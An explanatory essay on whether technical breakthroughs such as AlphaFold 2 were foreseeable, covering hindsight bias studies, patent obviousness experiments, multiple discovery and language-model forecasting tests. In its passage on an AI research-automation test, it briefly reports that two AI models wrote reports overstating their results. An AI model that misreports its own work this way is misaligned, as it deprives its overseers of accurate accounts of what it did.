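# How to judge in advance whether a technical breakthrough was foreseeable

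## What it means to call a breakthrough foreseeable

A breakthrough was foreseeable if people who knew what was on record beforehand had good reason to expect it. People argue about this after most large technical successes, and the arguments matter in practice because whoever foresaw the last breakthrough has a claim to be heard about the next one. These arguments are hard to settle because everyone taking part already knows the result.

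The most explicit argument of this kind concerns protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of the chemical units in its chain. Biologists had worked on the problem for about fifty years when AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted most of the shapes in a 2020 blind test with roughly the accuracy of laboratory measurement. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, treats AlphaFold 2 as the most prominent success of predictive AI in science. A public database now offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

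Some people say they foresaw AlphaFold2's success at predicting protein structures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, said in a 2021 discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that he had been on record since 2008 as expecting superintelligences to crack protein folding, and that it was "very obvious" they could. Specialists describe it as a surprise. AlQuraishi (2020), a computational biologist who had built a structure predictor himself, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid." Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) recalled in *Protein folds vs. protein folding* that few "thought it possible or saw it coming".

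Much of this conflict is only apparent. AlQuraishi was surprised mainly by the date, since he had expected such accuracy only towards the end of the decade, and Yudkowsky had named no date. By his own account, Yudkowsky had forecast that a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, would be enough, and "not the exact level where it became possible". A failure by AlphaFold 2 in 2020 would therefore not have counted against his forecast.

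### Four claims

"It was foreseeable" can mean that the problem could be solved at all, that a certain kind of method would solve it, that the solution would arrive by a certain date, or that a certain group would find it. Each can be true while the others are false.

Yudkowsky and AlQuraishi do disagree on the first claim. Yudkowsky thought it was clear in advance that protein structure prediction could be solved, partly because evolution had managed to work with proteins. AlQuraishi thinks nobody knew. He distinguishes engineering problems, where competent people can list the pieces a solution needs, from scientific problems, where the path is unknown and may take a year or a century. He considers structure prediction before 2020 a scientific problem.

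Whether the method was foreseeable is a separate question. Researchers had tried neural networks on the problem as early as 1997, according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Methods in Protein Bioinformatics* (2025), but deep learning became a serious rival to older statistical methods only around 2016. Someone who backed neural networks in the 1990s could have been right about the method but wrong by decades about the date. AlQuraishi said that such accuracy needed simulation of the physics, and admits that he might have been wrong about the method too.

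Sansom points out in *Changing the game in protein structure prediction* that the solution came from DeepMind, a generalist software company whose first successes were in games, rather than from a specialist laboratory or a drug company. Predicting this would have been a wild guess in 2010 but a reasonable one by 2019, because DeepMind had come top in the previous test, in 2018, on its first entry (Scientific American, *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*). A well-informed person in 2019 could have named DeepMind as the favourite and still expected the solution to take another ten years.

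*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) offers a more general case for this distinction. It examined 12,564 highly cited, disruptive papers from 1900 to 2020 and looked for "siblings", other breakthroughs that grew out of the same earlier work. It concludes that breakthroughs may be inevitable, while funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when they come. On this view, science would still have advanced if Rosalind Franklin's framework had prevailed over Watson and Crick's, or Alonzo Church's over Alan Turing's. But the sample includes only breakthroughs that happened, so it cannot show how many other problems looked just as ready to be solved and were never solved.

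A forecaster can be good at predicting the method behind an advance but poor at predicting whether or when it will happen. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and questioned six AI models about those that came after each model's training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing the right technical approach from four options, scoring 79% where guessing would give 25%. On whether an advance would happen, it scored 49%, about the same as chance and below the 57% it would have earned by always answering "no". All six models dated advances too late on average. However, each yes-or-no question asked whether one narrow finding would appear by a set month, so the scores don't separate whether it would happen at all from when.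 Choosing a method from a list is also easier than proposing one. When the models had to write out their own approach, the highest-scoring model got 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what the researchers had done.

The probabilities of the four claims also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reader in 2018 had put 95% on structure prediction being solvable, 10% on somebody solving it by the end of 2020 if so, 60% on the method being a neural network if that happened, and 50% on DeepMind being the winner if all the rest held. The whole story then had a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50, or just under 3%. For the same reader with the same evidence, the answer to "was it foreseeable?" ranges from 95% down to 3%, depending on how many of the claims "it" includes.

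### A probability with a date on it

A usable definition treats foreseeability as a matter of degree. The foreseeability of a claim C at time t is the probability P(C | E_t) that a well-informed person could justifiably have assigned to C, where E_t is the evidence available to that person at t.

The date matters because evidence accumulates, and the odds on a neural network were better after the 2018 test than in 1997. It also matters whose evidence goes into E_t, because the people who build a system see its scores before anyone else does. What they could foresee the month before an announcement doesn't show what an outsider could have foreseen. For most purposes, the published record is the fair choice.

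Two people who have read all the literature can still weigh it differently, so the justified probability will often be a range, such as 5% to 20%. A range still rules out some claims. Someone who says in hindsight that success by 2020 was 90% likely has to point to something in the 2018 literature that supports that figure.

Because the definition is based on evidence and reasons, the outcome alone does not show whether a breakthrough was foreseeable. If a forecaster gives each of fifty different events a 20% chance and judges all of them well, about ten will happen. To anyone who looks back only at those ten, the forecaster will seem to have been wrong, and a rival who gave all fifty a 90% chance will seem to have been right, despite being badly wrong about the other forty. People do tend to look back this way, and *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gave the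 tendency its name.

A single outcome does carry some information about which forecaster is better. If one forecaster says 20%, another says 90%, and the event happens, the odds shift towards the second by a factor of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. A moderate prior doubt about the second forecaster is enough to cancel that shift. A class on forecasting published by Edge (2015) describes a real example. Before the 2011 raid on the compound in Abbottabad, American advisers and intelligence officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living there between about 35% and 95%, with a median of about 75%. He was there, which favours the person at 95% over the one at 35% by less than three to one and leaves open whether somebody at 75% had read the evidence better than either.

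### Lucky guesses and surprised experts

Correctly predicting a rare event can even be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) derived this from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with three years of professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation, published quarterly in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters who had a big success by going against the consensus performed worst over the long term.

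NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who weigh all the available information seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare, while people who overreact to signals predict them often. Those who correctly predict an extreme outcome therefore include a disproportionate share of people who overreact. In a hypothetical group of 100 forecasters, ten predict an event every year, although it happens only one year in twenty. The other ninety are careful, and nine of them predict the event in a year when it is coming. When it happens, 19 people have predicted it, and ten of them predict it every year.

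Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast may still have been good, but the fact that it came true doesn't show that the reasons behind it were sound, so those need to be checked separately. For economic forecasters, a long record can partly replace that check, because a new inflation figure comes out every quarter. Protein structure prediction was solved only once, so forecasts of it can't build up a similar record.

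Expert surprise is also weaker evidence that a breakthrough was unforeseeable than it looks. An event that a good forecaster rated at 20% should be somewhat surprising when it happens. Experts can also misread their own literature, and foreseeability is defined by what the evidence supported, however people interpreted it at the time. Big advances may be especially likely to look improbable beforehand. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) reports, from patents and papers in the life and physical sciences, that surprise is the best available predictor of outsized success. Surprise there means a combination of ideas or fields that earlier work made unlikely, rather than experts' reactions, though the two probably go together.

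Still, surprise across nearly a whole field is some evidence that a breakthrough was hard to foresee. The people in the field had read the papers, so if the published evidence of 2018 had justified 90% confidence in a solution within two years, it would be odd for so few of them to have noticed.

### Which problem, and how hard

A claim about whether a problem can be solved also needs a clear statement of the problem, and a few terms from computer science help with this. An instance is a particular case of the problem. If the problem is packing a car for a holiday, one family's luggage and one car boot make an instance. The problem class is the whole set of cases that a packing method must handle, together with how often each kind comes up. Holiday cases mostly involve soft bags, with a little room to spare.

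Suppose someone who wants to make a car hard to pack chooses thirty rigid boxes of odd sizes that fit in only one arrangement. Worst-case difficulty is the work needed on the hardest instances of a given size, however rare they are. Typical-case difficulty is the work needed on the instances that actually arise. A parent who packs the car in ten minutes every August has shown that the typical-case difficulty is low, but not how high the worst-case difficulty is. Likewise, a proof that the worst case is intractable doesn't show that the family's usual luggage is hard to pack.

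AlQuraishi's description of what AlphaFold 2 could do in 2020 amounts to a class of problems and a success rate. He thought that, given a list of related sequences, it could predict the structure of an ordinary single protein chain to within 3 or 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) more than 90% of the time. His class leaves out proteins that need a metal or another helper molecule to take their shape, and those that hold it only as part of a larger complex. He says honest people can disagree about whether this counts as "solved", but he used the word because he thought the remaining cases had become engineering problems.

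### What the biologists were predicting

A protein is a chain of typically dozens to hundreds of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. The order of the amino acids is called the sequence. In water the chain folds into a compact shape, called the folded structure, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. About sixty years ago Christian Anfinsen and Edgar Haber showed that the purified protein ribonuclease folds back into its natural shape in salty water without help from the cell. As Chen and colleagues put it, sequence alone determines structure. In principle, then, a protein's structure could be worked out from its sequence.

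Measuring a protein's structure in the laboratory, by X-ray crystallography for instance, can take years. Researchers deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive that held almost 200,000 structures by 2022. Sequences are far cheaper to obtain, and biologists knew of more than 200 million proteins by the time of AlphaFold 2.

The many known protein sequences offer clues to a protein's shape. Related proteins in different species usually keep much the same shape even as their sequences diverge. Biologists align these sequences position by position in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA) and look for positions that change together. If a mutation at position 12 tends to accompany one at position 80, the two amino acids probably touch in the folded protein, and enough such pairs determine much of the shape. AlphaFold 2 takes an MSA as part of its input, so it uses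 more information than the single sequence from which Anfinsen's protein folded.

The blind test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which the structural biologist John Moult and colleagues have run every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of about a hundred proteins whose structures are not yet public and submit predictions, which assessors compare with the laboratory results. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40%, 60%, 85% and 95% of its amino acids within those distances scores 70.

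According to AlQuraishi, random predictions score about 20 on this scale, predictions with a roughly correct overall layout about 50, and those with an accurate layout about 70. Above 90, the fine details are also correct. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

### Three problems with one name

The term "protein folding" covers at least three problems. CASP tests only one of them, predicting a protein's final shape from its sequence.

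Predicting a protein's folded structure does not explain how the chain reaches it. Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2007), in *The protein folding problem*, list two questions of explanation alongside prediction: how the forces between atoms determine one structure, and how a chain with a vast number of possible shapes finds the right one so fast, sometimes in microseconds. AlphaFold 2's predictions do not resolve either question. They draw on patterns in structures that have already folded, which Chen and colleagues compare to skipping to the last scene of a film and learning how it ends but not why.

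Protein design is the reverse of prediction. It starts with a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that will produce it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was split between the two. Half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for prediction, and the other half, as Chemistry World reported, went to David Baker, a pioneer of protein design.

Even prediction is unfinished. Some proteins switch between two folds in response to signals in the cell, and *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) describes how AlphaFold struggles with their alternative shapes. The organizers of CASP nonetheless declared the problem solved for single chains in 2020. In 2022, Chen and colleagues sided with those who define solving protein folding as predicting structures from the underlying physics and chemistry, which nobody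 had done. Someone who bet in 2010 that protein folding would still be unsolved in 2022 would therefore have lost by the CASP organizers' standard but won by the one Chen and colleagues favored.

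## How knowing the outcome distorts the judgement

Anyone who reads the 2018 literature on protein structure prediction today already knows what happened in 2020. People who know an outcome tend to rate it as more predictable than people who don't, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The bias inflates the probability estimate used to judge whether a breakthrough was foreseeable, and most people who have it don't notice.

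### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in 1975 in three experiments, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. The four passages described the 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. Each came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that named one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

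These are the average answers for the Gurka war, from groups of 20 students:

| Outcome | Probability from students who read no ending | Probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| Sum | 99.7% | 170.6% |

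All the groups had the same passage, and the question was about it. The passage can't have justified probabilities totalling 171% for four rival outcomes.

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. Naming an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds rose by an average factor of just under 2, ranging from 1.2 to 3.5, and rose more for outcomes that had looked less likely. Suppose the evidence of 2018 justified a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2020. Doubling the odds would make that look like 18%, and multiplying them by 3.5 would make it look like 28%. Students reading about an unfamiliar war are a poor stand-in for biologists looking back on their own field, so these figures give only a rough idea of the size of the error.

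The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage included the statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkas won and 4.3 for those who read no ending. The same distortion can affect how people see the history of protein structure prediction. To someone who knows about AlphaFold 2, the rise of deep learning after 2016 looks like the obvious signal, and it's easy to overlook the two decades in which researchers had tried neural networks without solving the problem.

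In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still overestimated its likelihood by 9.2 points on average. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and overestimated the likelihood those students had given it by 8.7 points. Neither figure is significantly lower than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. So judging that experts must have foreseen a breakthrough is no safer than judging that you would have foreseen it yourself.

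Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. This is a good reason to give a forecast written down in 2008 more weight than anyone's memory of what they thought then.

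Some revision after the event is reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Four draws, with each ball put back afterwards, produce two of each colour, so the estimated chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, that estimate should rise, to 57% for someone who began by treating every mix as equally likely. AlphaFold 2's success is also good evidence that existing data and computers were enough to predict protein structures. It should change our view of how hard the problem was, but nobody had that evidence in 2018, so it shouldn't change our view of how hard people then had reason to think the problem was.

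### Replications and remedies

Later attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen (not the protein researcher) and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, meaning that the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who did not. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), who were also looking for a link with symptoms of depression, found no reliable effect.

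Hindsight bias is probably real and, in a typical study, moderate in size. Two failures out of three would be worrying if these were the only data, but *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

Knowing the outcome also affects judgements about science. In experiments that Slovic and Fischhoff published in 1977, some people learned the first result of a scientific study and others imagined getting that result. The first group was more confident that repeating the study would give the same result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 people and an effect size of 0.40.

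Telling people about the bias does little. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome removed 1.6 of the 10.8 points, which could have been chance. In the meta-analysis, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than the others. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group whether a town should take precautions against a flood, and two other groups whether it should have taken them, given that the flood had happened. One of those two groups judged with a procedure meant to counter hindsight, but its answers were not significantly different from the other's.

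Legal researchers have had one partial success in reducing the bias. According to *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), mock jurors in a commercial case showed much less bias after the defence lawyer warned them that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks". The same warning did not work when the question was whether an invention had been obvious.

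Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the bias more by asking people to explain how a study could have produced the opposite result than by warning them about the bias, though the task did not eliminate it. The equivalent for AlphaFold 2 would be to write a believable account, using only documents from 2018, of how DeepMind's second entry could have disappointed everyone. If that account is easy to write, a claim of 90% foreseeability is doubtful.

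### Mock jurors and obvious inventions

Patent law uses a test very close to foreseeability. An inventor can get a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious beforehand to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, ran the first experiment on how hindsight affects that judgement.

The cases came from real lawsuits. In one, an inventor wanted to teach people to pitch a baseball without a personal coach, and marked finger positions on a ball. In the other, the inventor wanted a fishing lure that tasted of salt, and put salt into the plastic. Mock jurors read about the field, the earlier products and the problem. Half of them also read a sentence that revealed the invention.

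Without that sentence, 34% of jurors called the baseball solution obvious, and with it 71% did. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. These figures come from Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison*, which pools the original baseball result with a repeat of it. Neither instructions that warned jurors about hindsight nor the courts' own legal tests helped significantly. Mandel also cites a study of another legal question in which hindsight changed the decisions of 24% of professional judges.

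Knowing the outcome may distort judgement partly because people have a more general inability to set aside what they know. Mandel recounts an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song and predicted that listeners would recognise it half the time. Listeners recognised it only 3% of the time. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, and somebody who knows how AlphaFold 2 works has a similar problem when reading papers from 2018.

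Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, doubt that Mandel found a bias. They point out that the two groups answered different questions. Jurors who didn't know the invention had to say whether *a* solution would be obvious, which includes whether there is one, while jurors who knew it only had to say whether *this* solution was obvious. They also object that a difference between the groups doesn't show which was right. The jurors had no training in the field, so they may have found the problem harder than a skilled person would, and seeing the solution may have corrected for that.

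They ran their own version, in which the problem was to design a low-priced toothbrush that cleaned between the teeth as well as floss does and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush does. Of the people who saw only the problem, 48% thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who also saw the solution. A third group learned that someone had solved the problem and saw four candidate designs, but wasn't told which was the real one. In this group, 38% called the real one obvious. A fourth group had the same information but first wrote down their own solutions, and 58% called the real one obvious.

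Lunney and Johnson conclude that people who engage with the problem, as a skilled person would, call designs obvious about as often as people with full hindsight do (70%). Their numbers don't really support this. They treat 38% as no different from the 48% of the group without hindsight, because a ten-point gap could easily be chance in groups of about fifty. But the fourth group's 58% is also ten points from 48%, so it fits foresight about as well as hindsight. The order of presentation also mattered a great deal. In the third group, 90% called the first design on the list obvious and 6% called the last one obvious.

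Their objection about the wording is a good one, though, and applies well beyond patent law. A person who knows AlphaFold 2's approach can easily shift from asking whether a solution was obvious to asking whether that approach was. Lunney and Johnson decide which group is right by what would be best for society, since patents exist to encourage invention. Foreseeability depends on what the earlier evidence supported, so a sentence revealing the answer should not change the result. Untrained jurors who don't see the sentence may still get it wrong.

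Hindsight may distort judgements of newcomers' work more than judgements of other work. Tan (2022) argues, from records of accepted and rejected patent applications, that evaluators are more likely to overrate an invention's obviousness when its inventors have moved into an area of technology they know less well. DeepMind was a newcomer of this sort to biology, so the same bias may affect judgements of its work there, although historians of biology may not judge as patent examiners do.

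Since warnings fail, the alternative is to hide the outcome from whoever is judging. *Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007) proposes splitting the patent decision in two, so that jurors consider obviousness before they learn what the invention was. The jurors would still know that somebody had invented something, because they would be hearing a patent case.

### A judge with an early cutoff

No human jury could judge AlphaFold 2 without knowing the outcome, because everyone who knows enough about proteins has heard of it. A language model is more promising because it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and its builders can in principle leave out everything written after a chosen date, called the knowledge cutoff.

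Several groups have built such models. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a series of them for research on financial markets, each on text available up to a particular year, so that knowledge of later news could not inflate a model's apparent skill at investing. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere built Ranke-4B, a family of models with much earlier cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946.

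Keeping later knowledge out of the judgement is harder than choosing a date for it. The easiest way to estimate how likely a solution to protein structure prediction by 2020 looked at the end of 2018 is to tell a current model to answer as if it were still 2018. This repeats Fischhoff's second experiment, with a model instead of people asked to ignore a known outcome. The model's training text contained thousands of pages about AlphaFold 2, and an instruction doesn't remove their influence.

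The researcher trains a new model on documents dated 2018 or earlier, but some of the dates are wrong. A web page that first appeared in 2015 may include a paragraph added in 2021, and a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. A single sentence about DeepMind's success in one of these documents can reveal the outcome.

The new model can continue a text but can't yet answer questions reliably. To teach it, the researcher needs example questions and answers, which tend to come from people living now or from newer models. What has happened since 2018 influences which topics they choose and which answers they treat as sensible. If the researcher also lets the model search the web, the results can include documents from after that year.

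The question itself can also hint at the outcome. Biology had hundreds of open problems in 2018, so someone who asks whether protein structure prediction would be solved by 2020 probably chose that problem and date because of what happened. A question that describes AlphaFold 2's design and asks if it would work reveals even more. The remedy is to ask an identically worded question about many problems, most of them still unsolved in 2020, and compare the answers.

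Researchers can check for large leaks of information from after the model's training cutoff by testing it on famous later events. This check is useful, but a model that can't name the winner of the 2020 American election may still have been trained on a single later paper about protein structure.

An early cutoff also limits a model's ability, because far less text survives from before 1914 than the internet now produces, and models trained on less text are generally weaker. A model trained only on text from before an old discovery may therefore not be good enough at physics to judge whether the discovery was foreseeable.

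Both difficulties affect the best-known proposal of this kind. Demis Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis intends this to test whether a machine has the full range of human mental abilities. The result would also be evidence about whether general relativity could have been discovered in 1911.

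Much of the material for general relativity was in print by 1911. In 1907 Einstein had noticed that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Yet when Einstein calculated in 1911 how far the sun bends starlight, he got half the value that the finished theory gives. He needed four more years, and much mathematical help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, to finish the theory. A model that failed the test would have failed to do something that no physicist had done by 1911 either.

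If the model wrote ten thousand theories and a physicist who knows the right equations picked out the one that matched, the physicist would have supplied part of the discovery. The fair procedure is to choose among the theories using only what a person could check in 1911, such as whether a theory gives the right drift in Mercury's orbit. The choice of 1911 is also somewhat suspect, because we make it knowing that the answer was four years away.

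### Predicting results that nobody has seen

One way to avoid old text altogether is to use discoveries too recent to be in the training data of today's models. Luo and colleagues did this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), with a test called BrainBench. Each item consists of two versions of a recent paper's abstract. The background and methods are the same, but one version has altered results, so that a brain region becomes less active, for example, instead of more active. The task is to pick the real one. The researchers took a language model's answer to be the version that was less surprising according to the model's own statistics. The models averaged 81% correct, against 63% for human neuroscientists and 50% for guessing.

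That striking gap suggests that the published literature contained a good deal of information about results that specialists would have called open. But researchers wrote the original abstracts after the results were in. People who know what they found tend to introduce the question in a way that leads up to it, and a model sensitive to wording can pick this up. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences with the changed results, accuracy fell sharply. So the models were using the rest of the abstract, which contains legitimate clues about the method along with any accidental ones.

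Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The task was to pick which of two ideas for improving an AI system had scored better on a set of standard tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on about 6,000 past comparisons and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It was right 77% of the time on 1,585 comparisons from after its knowledge cutoff. Strong models without the extra training did no better than chance.

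On the language-processing part of the test, 25 human experts scored 48.9%, about what coin-flipping would give, and the trained system scored 64.4%. The evidence therefore supported a better forecast than the experts made, although not a confident one. The system scored 77% on published comparisons but 63.6% on unpublished ideas, where nothing could have leaked. The drop may mean that published comparisons contain hints, or only that the unpublished ideas were harder to tell apart.

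### Recognizing an idea and inventing it

In both of these tests, the model only has to recognise the right answer when it sees it, rather than think of it. Models in the forecasting study by Wu, Lu and colleagues were far better at choosing an approach than at proposing one.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, directly tested AI agents' ability to invent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO in January 2026. Epoch let the agents run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and measured how much of SDPO's improvement their own methods could match.

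Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not been trained on SDPO. They achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better, but their training data included the method, so their scores are weak evidence of the ability to invent. A rediscovery test soon stops working because the published answer enters the training data of the next generation of models, and evaluators then have to find a new discovery to test.

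The spoiled half of the experiment is still informative. The newer models knew about SDPO but did not fully match it, so having the idea was evidently not enough. Some of the first two models' shortfall may therefore have come from poor experiments or faulty code, and the test can't separate those causes from a failure to think of the method.

Another group avoided the leak by testing agents on unpublished research, in the "shadow evaluations" described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars of resources to answer them. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

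According to the logs, the agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them early based on poor or artificial data. They also stopped with less than half of one budget spent. In these two cases, coming up with a promising idea was easier than judging that it deserved more work, though the multiple-choice tests suggest the reverse. Choosing the better of two finished ideas is easier than persisting with an unfinished one after a bad first result. However, the reviewers knew that machines had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach.

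If the task was invention, such a failure is very weak evidence that a breakthrough was unforeseeable. In the SDPO case, we know that people found the method from the literature of the time, and the models' failure doesn't change that. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model reinvents 15% of foreseeable breakthroughs and 1% of unforeseeable ones. If it succeeds on a particular breakthrough, and nothing has leaked, the odds that this one was foreseeable rise by a factor of 15. If it fails, the odds are multiplied by 0.85 / 0.99, or about 0.86, a drop of only 14%.

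Recognition is the better test for most disputes, because most of them are about a claim that somebody could have stated in advance. A biologist in 2018 could have put a probability on the sentence "a neural network will predict most protein structures to laboratory accuracy by the end of 2020" without inventing AlphaFold 2. A useful experiment would be to give a model with a 2018 training cutoff several hundred claims like that one, drawn from many fields and mostly ones that turned out false, and have it assign each a probability. If about a tenth of the claims it rated at 10% came true, and about half of those it rated at 50%, its estimate for the protein claim would be informative.

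## The evidence historians and patent courts use

To assess old breakthroughs, historians and patent judges look for inventors who reached the same result independently, the date the last necessary part became available, records of failed attempts, and what specialists wrote and paid for before they knew the outcome. This evidence can show that an advance was ripe, meaning that the knowledge and tools for it existed and people were looking for it. The same evidence less readily shows that anyone had good reason to expect success.

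### Discoveries made more than once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office. Sociologists have long collected such cases. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know it in advance. Robert Merton had found more than 260 cases by 1961, and noticed that scholars kept rediscovering the pattern. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once knowledge and tools have built up and enough researchers are focused on the problem.

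These lists show that double discoveries happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the single discoveries too, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* Studies that count both find low rates. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists and mathematicians in 1966, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Since the average project is about half finished, Clancy doubles this to roughly 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein had better data from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit a finished structure before they publish it. Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team had been working on 2.9% of proteins. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2% to 3% a year, an idea that its author drops will more likely than not stay unpublished for twenty years.

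The rate is much higher for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. He found that more than one inventor had described or attempted 105 of them, and that 72, or 38%, had more than one success or near-success. The rate is probably higher mainly because important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein predicted how much attention each protein's structure would get, using only what scientists knew before they started work, and found far more teams working on the promising ones.

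Even a rate of 38% leaves room for many ripe inventions that nobody made. Suppose, as a simple model, that ripe inventions get an average of 0.9 independent inventors before news of a success spreads, and that chance alone decides how many each one gets (a Poisson distribution). Then 41% get no inventor in that period, and historians never hear of them. Another 37% get exactly one inventor, and 23% get two or more. Among the inventions that somebody makes, about 38% therefore have more than one inventor.

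The count also depends on how loosely one describes an invention. "Electric light" had many inventors, more than the bamboo filament did. Lemley notes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that Edison did not invent the light bulb, but found a bamboo fibre that worked better in a lamp Sawyer and Man had developed.

Near-simultaneous success doesn't show that the people involved expected to succeed. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance, each should expect to fail, but there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds and a 62% chance that two or more do. An observer who knew about all ten could have predicted that at least one would succeed, even though no team could have predicted its own success.

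No other group independently developed an equivalent of AlphaFold 2 at about the same time. David Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, a program that came close to its accuracy, in mid-2021, but only after seeing DeepMind present the outline of its method. This is only weak evidence that the solution was less ripe for invention in 2020 than the telephone was in 1876, because few groups could match DeepMind's computers and staff.

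### When the last part arrived

Historians can also ask when an invention first became possible. Powered flight needed an engine that produced a lot of power for its weight. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), such engines appeared around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew about fifteen years later, in 1903. The delay was much longer for the stethoscope, since René Laennec's first one, in 1816, was a rolled-up tube of paper.

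A person watching engines improve in the 1890s had good reason to think flight was near, because the lack of a suitable engine had held it back and several teams were trying to use the new ones. Nobody in 1750 had a similar reason to expect the stethoscope soon. People had been able to make one for so long that this didn't help predict when someone would.

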